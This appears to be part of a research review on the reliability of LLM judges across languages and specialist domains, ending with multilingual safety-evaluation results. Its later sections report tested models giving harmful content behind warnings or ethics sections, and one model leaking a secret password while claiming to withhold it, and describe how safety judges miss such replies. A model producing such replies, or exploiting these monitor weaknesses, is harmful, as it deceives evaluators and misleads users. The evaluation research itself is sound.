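Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They give the average as about 0.3, but the average over all the judges and tasks they report is 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. On the yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.34, and Llama 3.3 the lowest, 0.16. Aya Expanse scored 0.27, the same as Qwen 2.5. Larger versions of Qwen were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and on translation the 14-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion one.

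The judges tended to agree with their own English verdicts more in other European languages than in low-resource ones. On reading questions, kappa with English ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German. For maths answers in Telugu, it was as low as 0.002.

Every answer that the judges graded in this experiment was the dataset's own reference answer. The right verdict was therefore always "correct", and a judge that accepted everything would have had perfect accuracy. The experiment could show how often judges rejected correct answers, but not how often they accepted wrong ones. Fu and Liu explain that they left out wrong answers because it is hard to obtain ones that match across languages.

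Using only correct answers also lowers kappa, because of the same kappa paradox that arises when unsafe responses are rare. The last two columns below are calculated from Fu and Liu's accuracy and kappa figures.

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95% | 96% |
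| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3, reading questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 67% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 55% | 79% |

On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted more of the correct answers than GPT-4o and more often gave the same verdict in two languages, yet its kappa was less than half of GPT-4o's. The highest kappa in the experiment was GPT-4o's on summaries, where it rejected a third of the reference answers.

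An average kappa of 0.2 or 0.3 therefore means that when a judge rejected a correct answer in one language, it often accepted the same answer in another, not that its verdicts were close to random. This affected only a few answers in a hundred for GPT-3.5 on reading questions. It is a serious problem for Llama 3.3, because the model rejected a fifth of the correct answers, and the language heavily influenced which ones. Some of the differences may also come from uneven translation quality.

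The findings on model size and multilingual training also need careful interpretation. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) found that large judges matched human judgments better than small ones in almost every model family and language. This is compatible with the earlier finding on model size, because a small judge can be as consistent as a large one but less accurate. The same paper found that training a judge on data in one language generally improved it in all languages, but did not necessarily make it better in that language than a judge trained on another. Aya Expanse is weak evidence against multilingual training because it was less than half the size of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 and differed from them in many other ways.

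### Agreement with native speakers

Checking a judge's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with those of people who know the language. Watts and colleagues did this using replies from 30 models in ten languages, with 20 prompts per language that native speakers wrote independently. GPT-4 and three native speakers compared the same pairs of replies and scored the same individual replies.

| Prompts | Pairs: between speakers | Pairs: speakers and GPT-4 | Single replies: between speakers | Single replies: speakers and GPT-4 |
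|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed with the speakers nearly as well as they agreed with one another when comparing pairs of replies, but it did much worse when judging single replies, which is what a safety evaluation needs. These figures probably understate the shortfall, because Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three speakers, which should be steadier than any one speaker's.

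GPT-4's rankings of the models were nevertheless quite similar to the speakers'. Watts and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.76 for rankings based on pairs of replies, which means that about 88% of pairs of models were in the same order. It averaged 0.65 for rankings based on single replies.

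Rankings can agree better than individual verdicts because random errors partly cancel out over many replies. In Marathi, GPT-4 had very low agreement with the speakers on individual pairs, yet tau for the rankings was 0.82. Each Marathi model appeared in 220 different comparisons, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong.

Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out in a measured rate of unsafe replies. Even rankings become less accurate when the errors favour one model. GPT-4, for example, ranked itself 1.4 positions higher on average than the speakers did.

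The results also varied by language in ways that the number of speakers doesn't predict. Bengali has far more speakers than Gujarati, but tau for single replies was 0.43 in Bengali and 0.75 in Gujarati.

*MM-Eval* (2024) tests whether judges can pick the better of two responses. This avoids one weakness of Fu and Liu's experiment, because a judge gains nothing by accepting every response. The benchmark covers 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, and a further set of items tests language consistency in 122 languages. It focuses on problems specific to multilingual text instead of simply translating an English benchmark. *MM-Eval* tested 12 judges and reward models (models that score responses during training). Those that excelled in English had "considerable room for improvement" in other languages, and their scores were "unfair and inconsistent" in lower-resourced ones.

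A judge may also rank models differently in different languages. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings. On simple measures such as the variety of words used, the models ranked in much the same order in all three languages. But when judges scored coherence and instruction-following, some rankings reversed from one language to another, and some correlations were close to zero.

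Chung and Freienthal conclude that the judging changed between languages while the models' relative quality stayed the same. That is plausible, but identical settings don't guarantee it, because one model may write more coherent Finnish than Hungarian. The simple measures were stable, but they can't rule this out, since a text can have a varied vocabulary and still make no sense. Human scores in all three languages would show whether the conclusion is right, but the study had only a small set, from Estonian speakers.

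### Conflicting results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges still do worse in low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues found no meaningful drop when they checked the judges in their translation test against three professional linguists, who scored 300 of the texts translated into another language and back. The correlation between the judges' average score and the linguists' was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages such as Assamese and Dzongkha.

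In the Bashkir study, the correlation between judges and native speakers was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for language correctness. The last was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with only 100 texts, the result is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.35, so the judges may have had a slight ability to assess language correctness. The criterion was clear enough, since the speakers agreed about it as well as they did about grammar.

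The difference in task is enough to explain why Burkert and colleagues saw no drop. Their judges compared the original English sentence with its back-translation from Dzongkha, without seeing the Dzongkha text. The researchers chose this design because they considered judges unreliable at reading low-resource languages. Their result therefore can't show that a judge can grade a reply in Dzongkha. If anything, it supports the idea that weak comprehension is one cause of error, because the disadvantage of low-resource languages disappeared when the judges didn't have to read them.

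Averaging scores raised the correlation between judges and linguists in Burkert and colleagues' test, from about 0.65 for a single judge and a single linguist to 0.78 for the two averages. But Arabov and Khaybullina also averaged scores, from three judges and three speakers, so averaging doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

The quality of the judges could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Burkert and colleagues used small commercial models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are probably stronger than the open models in the Bashkir study. A better judge might have done better on Bashkir, but these studies can't show how much better because they used different tasks as well as different judges.

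Burkert and colleagues' grammar test, which included models released up to June 2026, is the closest these studies come to testing frontier models as judges. On sentences designed to fool models, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct sentences, which gives a Youden's J of 0.36. Claude Fable 5 had a J of 0.34. Models did much better on the same kind of test when the linguists had not selected the sentences for difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on a correlation measure for which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

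Current frontier models can therefore catch most ordinary grammatical errors, and older results, such as those for GPT-4, may make today's judges look worse than they are. The grammar test can't show whether models do worse in low-resource languages, because it uses different sentences for each language. Nearly all models scored at or below chance in Japanese and Polish as well as in Khmer and Fijian, while most scored above chance in Kinyarwanda.

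The translation scores can be compared across languages, and they show the gap between high- and low-resource languages narrowing. From the oldest to the newest models tested, the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

None of these studies compares a frontier judge with native speakers on whole replies in a low-resource language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026), based on 1.07 million judge scores, still advises validating the judge and the prompting method for each language before using them.

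## Why judges make more errors in specialist domains

An LLM judge can lack the medical knowledge to tell whether a drug dose is right, even when it handles the language of the reply well. This can happen as easily in English as in Fijian, and it is harder to notice than a weakness in the language, because a model that writes fluent medical prose seems qualified to grade it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. The legal studies are few and small, and there is even less evidence on finance.

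### Questions the judge can't answer

LLM judges have trouble grading answers to questions they can't answer correctly themselves. *No Free Labels* (2025) found this by comparing judges' grades with human labels of whether models' answers were correct. Some of the questions were about finance and accounting, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in another company differ. Giving the judges correct reference answers written by humans helped a lot. Even a weak judge with these references agreed with the human labels more than a strong judge with references written by a model.

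High overall accuracy can hide a judge's weakness on questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a judge grades one reply to each of 1,000 questions and can answer 900 of the questions itself. The tested model gets 40 of those 900 wrong, and the judge catches 36 of the errors. The other 100 questions are hard for the tested model too, so it gets 60 wrong, and the judge catches only 18. If the judge also passes every correct reply, its accuracy is 95%, even though it missed 46 of the 100 wrong replies.

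Judges may make more errors in specialist domains when they come from the same model family as the model being tested. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models share training data and therefore gaps in knowledge. An error that neither model recognises is then marked correct. Of the 49 healthcare studies in the review, 27 used only GPT models as judges. The review doesn't estimate how often shared gaps lead to missed errors. A study would need people to check the replies to find out, and 13 of the 49 had no human evaluators.

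Statistical corrections based on a few human labels can't fully make up for a judge's lack of domain knowledge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A judge needs expert knowledge even when it has a good reference answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open-ended answers to modified exam questions. The original answer key did not always give the only correct answer, so the judge needed medical knowledge to recognise the alternatives. Its agreement with medical experts, measured by kappa, was 0.649.

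### Fluent and well-organised errors

When the judge and the experts disagreed about the Polish answers, the experts tended to focus on clinically relevant errors. The judge relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference and often missed errors of context. For example, an answer could name the right drug, add a second one that is dangerous in combination with it, and still closely match the reference's wording.

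Judges also make this kind of mistake when they have no reference answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that some judges rewarded fluent but inaccurate text, mistook clear organisation for completeness and took an assertive tone as a sign of credibility. In one study of clinical summaries, some judges' scores correlated less strongly with expert ratings than those from BERTScore, a simple automatic measure of text similarity. In another study, on predicting hospital diagnosis codes, judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the tested models look better than they were.

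A judge that relies on familiar wording should do worse when the wording is less familiar, and one result in the same review fits this. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it dropped to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Kappa also depends on the balance of labels, so a different balance could explain part of the drop.

In finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) warns that a system can do well on tone and fluency but fail on factual accuracy, privacy or referring customers to a human when needed. A single quality score could hide such failures. The paper recommends scoring each quality separately, checking the scores against human-rated examples, and having experts periodically check high-risk uses.

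### Missing information

Omissions are especially hard for judges. A judge can check a false statement in the text against its knowledge, but detecting an omission requires knowledge of what a good answer would have included. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested this with replies to patients' questions. It defines a reply as incomplete if it lacks something the patient needs to know to stay safe or get treatment in time.

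DeLucia and colleagues used two sets of English replies. The first, MedExpert, has 540 replies from five models to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each reply left out and how harmful each omission could be, and 34% of the replies had an omission rated worse than mild. The second set came from HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. DeLucia and colleagues selected 1,281 conversations and counted a reply as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of the completeness criteria, and 77% of the replies were incomplete.

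The judges were Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), a version of Llama with extra biomedical training called OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini. Each used several rubrics, from a three-point scale to a question-specific checklist. DeLucia and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the judges' scores separated complete from incomplete replies. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete reply a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. OpenBioLLM did no better than ordinary Llama despite its biomedical training.

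The table shows how this affects individual verdicts made with a five-point rubric based on potential harm. The last two columns are calculated from DeLucia and colleagues' figures. The judge's task is to catch incomplete replies, so sensitivity is the share of incomplete replies it flags.

| Judge | Replies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | HealthBench | 27% | 91% | 0.18 |
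| Llama 3.3 with examples | HealthBench | 68% | 53% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 Mini | HealthBench | 68% | 63% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MedExpert | 93% | 11% | 0.04 |

GPT-5 Mini had a sensitivity of 93% on MedExpert, but it flagged about nine in ten of all replies, including most of the complete ones. Adding graded examples to Llama's prompt, with an instruction to search for missing information, more than doubled its sensitivity on HealthBench. Youden's J barely changed, because Llama had mostly become stricter with every reply rather than better at distinguishing complete replies from incomplete ones.

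Such a judge can't save clinicians much work by choosing which replies they should check. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would have to read 90–92% of all replies, about as many as if they picked at random.

The HealthBench results are weaker evidence than those from MedExpert because GPT-4.1, not a physician, decided which criteria each reply met. DeLucia and colleagues excluded one set of results for this reason. When the judges used the same physician-written checklists as GPT-4.1, their AUC rose to 0.85–0.93, which mainly shows that the models agreed with one another about the checklists. The study didn't test the strongest available models, which might do better.

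In an earlier test by Diekmann and colleagues, OpenBioLLM's ratings of missing content matched human ratings 89% of the time, but the same model did no better than chance in the newer study. The two results may be compatible, because if few replies in the earlier test had serious omissions, a judge could reach 89% raw agreement without being able to detect them.

### The same verdict for different reasons

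A judge and a clinician may both call a reply incomplete but identify different omissions. In one case from DeLucia and colleagues' study, the clinician noticed that a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy failed to warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge instead faulted the reply for not listing symptoms that call for medical help and conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make the exercise unsafe.

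DeLucia and colleagues compared the reasons in 8,725 cases where both had called a reply incomplete:

- In 24.6%, the judge identified the clinician's main concern.
- In 45.2%, the reasons overlapped but the details differed.
- In 30.2%, the reasons were entirely different.

GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons, guided by a few examples the researchers had labelled, so the percentages are rough. The scoring was fairly lenient, because a judge got full credit for naming the clinician's concern even if it also listed several others.

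If a judge's verdicts are right, wrong reasons for them may not distort a simple count of incomplete replies. But if the judge flags a reply for an omission that clinicians consider unimportant, its verdict matches theirs by luck and may not match on the next set of replies. A developer who uses the judge's comments to improve a chatbot would also fix the wrong things.

The disagreements suggest that judges apply a different standard from clinicians. A layperson might judge a reply's completeness by how many topics it covers, whereas a clinician looks for missing facts that could harm the patient. Depending on the rubric, 50–81% of the judges' false alarms were about gaps the clinician considered non-essential. In 49–77% of the missed cases, the judge showed no sign of having detected the omission that worried the clinician.

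Adding examples to the prompt helped the judges notice omissions but not assess how much they mattered. On the three-point scale, the share of misses in which the judge failed to notice the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share in which it noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points. The judges also began to demand more detail than a patient needs, as if the reader were a doctor.

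### How agreement varies across medical tasks

Judges can do well on medical tasks when the criteria are clear. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, agreement with human experts ranged as follows:

| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation, such as summaries of records | 0.82–0.93 |
| Semi-structured assessments | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

The trend is plausible because a judge can check a summary against the record but must rely on its own medical knowledge to grade a diagnosis. The size of the gap is less certain because the review combines different statistics. The two ends of its range for complex reasoning appear to be a correlation from one benchmark and an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct) from another. Elsewhere, the review gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning, which overlaps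 with the figures for structured tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues kept the statistics separate and found that, across 13 studies, the correlation between judges' and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Correlations differed widely even between tasks that sound similar. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one dimension of a rubric for psychosocial safety, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 on counselling replies rated for safety. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge that graded "safety" well in one study will do so in another.

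A high correlation also doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. A judge that scores every reply one point higher than the experts do correlates perfectly with them, yet it will pass replies that they would fail.

Comparing two replies can also be difficult. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2024), registered dietitians and clinical psychologists compared pairs of outputs in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with the LLM judges 68% of the time. If there were no ties, guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so 68% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. The 68% agreement rate is well below the 85% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on general questions, though the judges and questions differed.

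A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend as much on the reference label as on the task. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree, because either verdict then counts as correct.

### Legal judgments

Legal work often requires interpretation, so an LLM judge can know the rules and still apply them differently from a lawyer. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to act out the mediation of real civil disputes from China. Three LLM judges then rated the parties' satisfaction, how far they had reached a consensus, and the risk that they would go to court. Three legal experts rated the same 50 cases on each measure. The table shows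 the kappas.

| Rating | Between experts | Judges and experts | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.229–0.358 | 0.409–0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519–0.541 | 0.820–0.905 |
| Risk of litigation | 0.613 | 0.672–0.704 | 0.679–0.765 |

The judges agreed with the experts least on satisfaction, where the experts also agreed least with one another. This is partly because the parties were language models playing a role, so they had no real feelings to assess. Litigation risk is closer to what lawyers assess in practice, and the judges did at least as well as the experts on it, though 50 cases are too few to show that they did better.

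*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found much weaker agreement between LLM judges and a legal expert on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges read passages selected from the facts of a case and decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. Kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the judge, the prompt and the question.

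The study used only 30 documents, drawn from ten cases with passages from three sources each. The best kappa, 0.40, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anything from almost none to strong. A single expert provided all the reference labels, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The judges were also older open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. The results are a reason to test an LLM judge on legal tasks before using it, but they can't show how accurate a current one would be.

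A third study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), compared a language model's grades with those of human examiners on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The grades diverged substantially. The three models that took the exam scored 70 to 74 points on its multiple-choice test, while the examiners expected more than 90%. A judge with similar knowledge would have graded answers to many questions it couldn't answer itself.

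### Whether expert disagreement sets a ceiling

Low agreement between a judge and experts can reflect disagreement among the experts rather than errors by the judge. When two physicians disagree about a reply, no judge can agree with both. Some of the best evidence comes from HealthBench, which compared a model's decisions with physicians' on whether a reply met a criterion that physicians had written. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely scores match) of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

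*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians grade the same answers to 200 questions. Their average kappa on whether an answer was correct was 0.612, and the strongest judges came close to it. The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.208. A judge with an alpha of 0.2 on difficulty would therefore do about as well as a physician, while a kappa of 0.2 on correctness would be far below physician performance.

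A judge that matches the experts' level of agreement may still be less accurate than they are. Many studies measure how often two experts agree with each other but, like Watts and colleagues, compare the judge with the combined verdict of several people, which is easier to agree with. Suppose that half of a set of replies are unsafe and that three experts each label 85% of the replies correctly, with independent errors. Any two experts would agree on about 75% of the replies, while the majority verdict would be correct on about 94%. A judge whose errors were also independent could then agree with the majority on about 75% of the replies while labelling only 78% correctly.

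| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 74.5% |
| A judge that is 85% accurate with the majority of the experts | 80.7% |
| A judge that is 78% accurate with the majority of the experts | About 74.5% |

The 78% judge seems to match the experts but makes nearly 50% more mistakes than each of them. Chen and colleagues' mediation study used this kind of comparison, so its kappas make the judges look somewhat more reliable than they are.

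LLM judges may also share the same errors, whereas experts' errors tend to differ from one another. On consensus in the mediation study, the kappas between judges were 0.82 or more, but no judge had a kappa above 0.55 with the experts. The judges apparently shared a standard that differed from the lawyers'. Adding more judges of this kind to a panel would mostly repeat the same verdict, whereas adding more experts usually makes the verdict more reliable.

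HealthBench's results also apply to a narrower task than most judges perform. Physicians had already written down what a good reply should contain, and the model only had to check each point. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, the judges mostly had to work out for themselves what was missing. The study doesn't report how well clinicians agreed with one another, so disagreement between them might explain some of the poor results, but it is a less convincing explanation for the many cases in which the judge didn't notice the omission.

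Expert disagreement therefore excuses a judge's low score only when the experts have graded the same replies on the same criterion and the comparison between them is fair. Even then, the judge's verdicts are no more useful. If physicians can't agree on which replies are dangerous, a judge that agrees with them as little as they agree with each other can't establish the rate of dangerous replies either. The evaluators may first need to define "dangerous" more clearly.

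### One criterion at a time

Different criteria require different abilities, so good agreement on one is weak evidence of good agreement on another. A judge can check whether a reply invents facts about a patient just by comparing it with the case notes, but to check whether the treatment is safe, it has to know about drug interactions, urgent risks and what happens if treatment is delayed.

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had six physicians rate model-written second opinions on difficult published cases, using a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers then tuned a separate instruction for each criterion to bring the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, closer to the physicians' scores. The table shows the judge's average error, in points, on cases not used for tuning.

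| Criterion | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of specialists for the case | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Treatment and further tests | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Tuning halved the judge's error on factual accuracy but did not reduce its error on safety. An error of about one point is large on this scale, where 1 means a major deficiency and 2 means mostly adequate. A team that validated this judge on factual accuracy and then relied on its safety scores would be badly misled.

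The individual figures are uncertain because the published averages suggest that each rests on very few physician ratings, perhaps six to nine. A small difference between two criteria may therefore mean nothing. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining the judges into a panel helped only a little.

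An average across criteria can hide these differences. A judge with an error of 0.3 points on each of nine criteria and 1.7 points on safety has an average error of 0.44 points, which looks acceptable. Each criterion that matters to the decision needs its own comparison with experts.

### Medical answers in low-resource languages

Very few studies test a judge on a specialist subject in a low-resource language. *HealMed* (2026) comes closest. Medical experts and an LLM judge scored the same answers to medical questions in Thai, Chinese and Japanese on five-point scales. Three models each answered 15 questions, giving only 45 answers per language. The concordance coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores match, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

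| Language | Judge's scores within one point of the experts' | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The amount of training data would predict the opposite result, since Thai is in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' classification and Japanese is in class 5. The gap between Thai and Japanese is probably too large to be chance, but the language may not be the cause. For example, the experts who graded the Japanese answers may have applied a stricter standard than those who graded the Thai ones. Thai is also one of the better-supported low-resource languages, so the result is weak evidence about Amharic or Lao.

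The German and Polish studies show that a judge can agree fairly well with medical experts outside English, but both languages have plenty of text. Watts and colleagues included health and finance prompts in Indian languages, but compared GPT-4 with ordinary speakers of each language, who may miss a medical error.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found eight papers that did not check their LLM judges against human labels or known correct answers. Three of these used the judges to grade replies in low-resource languages. One of them had three commercial models score answers to questions in Yoruba.

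It is unclear whether problems of language and expertise simply add up or whether one makes the other worse. For example, a judge that can't identify a condition from its Amharic name can't assess advice on treating it, even if it could assess the same advice in English. Someone evaluating an Amharic health assistant will find almost no published error rates to rely on, and will need labels from clinicians who speak Amharic.

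## What tests of safety verdicts have found

Most of the studies so far had judges grade whether an answer was correct, complete or well written, whereas a safety judge decides whether a reply would help someone do harm. Few researchers have compared safety verdicts in languages other than English with those of native speakers. Agreement in these comparisons ranged from 57% in Amharic to more than 95% in Swahili and Malay, but much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers chose replies and counted labels.

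### Ten languages and one judge

The broadest test was led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The tests ran up to February 2025, and Vij and colleagues published the results in January 2026. The participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across nine languages and gave them, along with the English originals, to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters). The full set had 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards).

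A third model, which Vij and colleagues don't name, judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. After some small trials, the organisers chose it for its balance of cost and performance. Human annotators then made the same two decisions. The table shows how often their decisions differed from the judge's.

| Language | Judge and annotators differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
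| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The amount of training data doesn't predict this order. Japanese has the highest figure although it is one of the best-resourced languages, while Swahili has one of the lowest.

The choice of prompts explains part of the order. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreements in every non-English language tested with them, but the Cantonese and Farsi sets included no jailbreak prompts. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts, all on privacy or intellectual property, so its low figure may just reflect easier material.

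The figures also seem to include disagreements about refusals. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators differed on acceptability in 3% of cases and on refusal in 8% in two of the three datasets, so the overall 8.3% can't count only disagreements about acceptability. If a judge misses a polite refusal but still accepts the reply, the measured rate of unsafe replies doesn't change.

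### Warnings followed by harmful content

The judge and the annotators most often disagreed about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The reply explained what kind of hair the test needs and how to store it, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning. The annotator rejected it because the tone and level of detail seemed to encourage the test.

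This error was also common in English, especially on privacy prompts, so poor comprehension of the language can't be the main reason for it. It also occurred on English text in the Telugu test. A user asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model replied entirely in English, giving a step-by-step procedure that ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the reply because it discussed ethics.

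Replies in English were common in several tests. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the replies in one Japanese test were in English. The Telugu and Japanese figures therefore partly measure how well the judge grades English replies.

A similar error occurred in French. A model told to keep a password secret wrote that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge cited the model's statement that it couldn't reveal the password and concluded that the secret was safe.

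Other errors depended on the language. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only when they came at the beginning of a reply, so it missed those that started with an explanation. Farsi refusals often do, possibly because a blunt "no" would sound rude. In Swahili, the judge labelled many more replies as refusals than the annotators did, and it marked some safe replies as unacceptable. Finding the judge too lenient in Japanese would therefore not show that it is too lenient in Swahili.

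### Missed replies in Japanese

A discrepancy rate combines misses with false alarms. The Japanese team counted the two separately in 400 replies from each model to the prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime. The last three rows are calculated from the team's counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, according to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
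| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Raw agreement on acceptability | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge rated 10.3% of Model 1's replies and 2.8% of Model 2's as unacceptable, while the annotators rated 20.3% and 7.5% as unacceptable. The judge ranked the two models correctly, but a developer relying on the judge and requiring a rate below 5% would have approved Model 2 by mistake.

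The judge caught a smaller share of Model 2's unacceptable replies, but raw agreement was still higher for Model 2 because so few of its replies were unacceptable.

The Japanese team considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. It would be useful for removing some bad replies without losing good ones, but much less useful for deciding which replies people should check, because reviewers would never see 59 of the 111 unacceptable replies.

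The absence of false alarms may also be misleading, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. In 800 cases, they never overruled the judge when it called a reply unacceptable or a refusal. The judge may have been right every time, but people also tend to go along with a verdict they have already seen. If the verdicts influenced the annotators, the real disagreement was larger than the published figures. The Japanese team recommends hiding the verdicts in future.

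The human labels have other weaknesses. One annotator per language labelled all the replies in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. South Korea had four reviewers, who disagreed significantly in several cases and sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading. The published results also come from a single run per language, although trial runs in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent results.

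### Three judges in six African languages

Akinode and colleagues used stronger reference labels to check the judge for *TukaBench*, their benchmark of harmful prompts in African languages. They took 1,500 replies from five models, which had all answered the same 50 prompts in six languages. Three native speakers of each language independently labelled every reply in that language as refused, harmful or deflected, and the majority label became the reference.

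GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers on 65.1% of the replies. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better, at 69.5% and 68.2%. The third column below, calculated from the speakers' labels, shows the minimum agreement a judge would reach by giving every reply the most common label in its language.

| Language | Deflections, according to speakers | Always the commonest label | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
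|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 63.2% | 57% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| Igbo | 51.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Yoruba | 38.8% | 36% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Chichewa | 22.0% | 39% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Hausa | 9.6% | 46% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Swahili | 9.2% | 60% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |

In Amharic, GPT-4.1 did no better than a judge that labelled every reply a deflection. In Swahili it scored 79.8%, but a judge that labelled every reply a refusal would have scored at least 60%.

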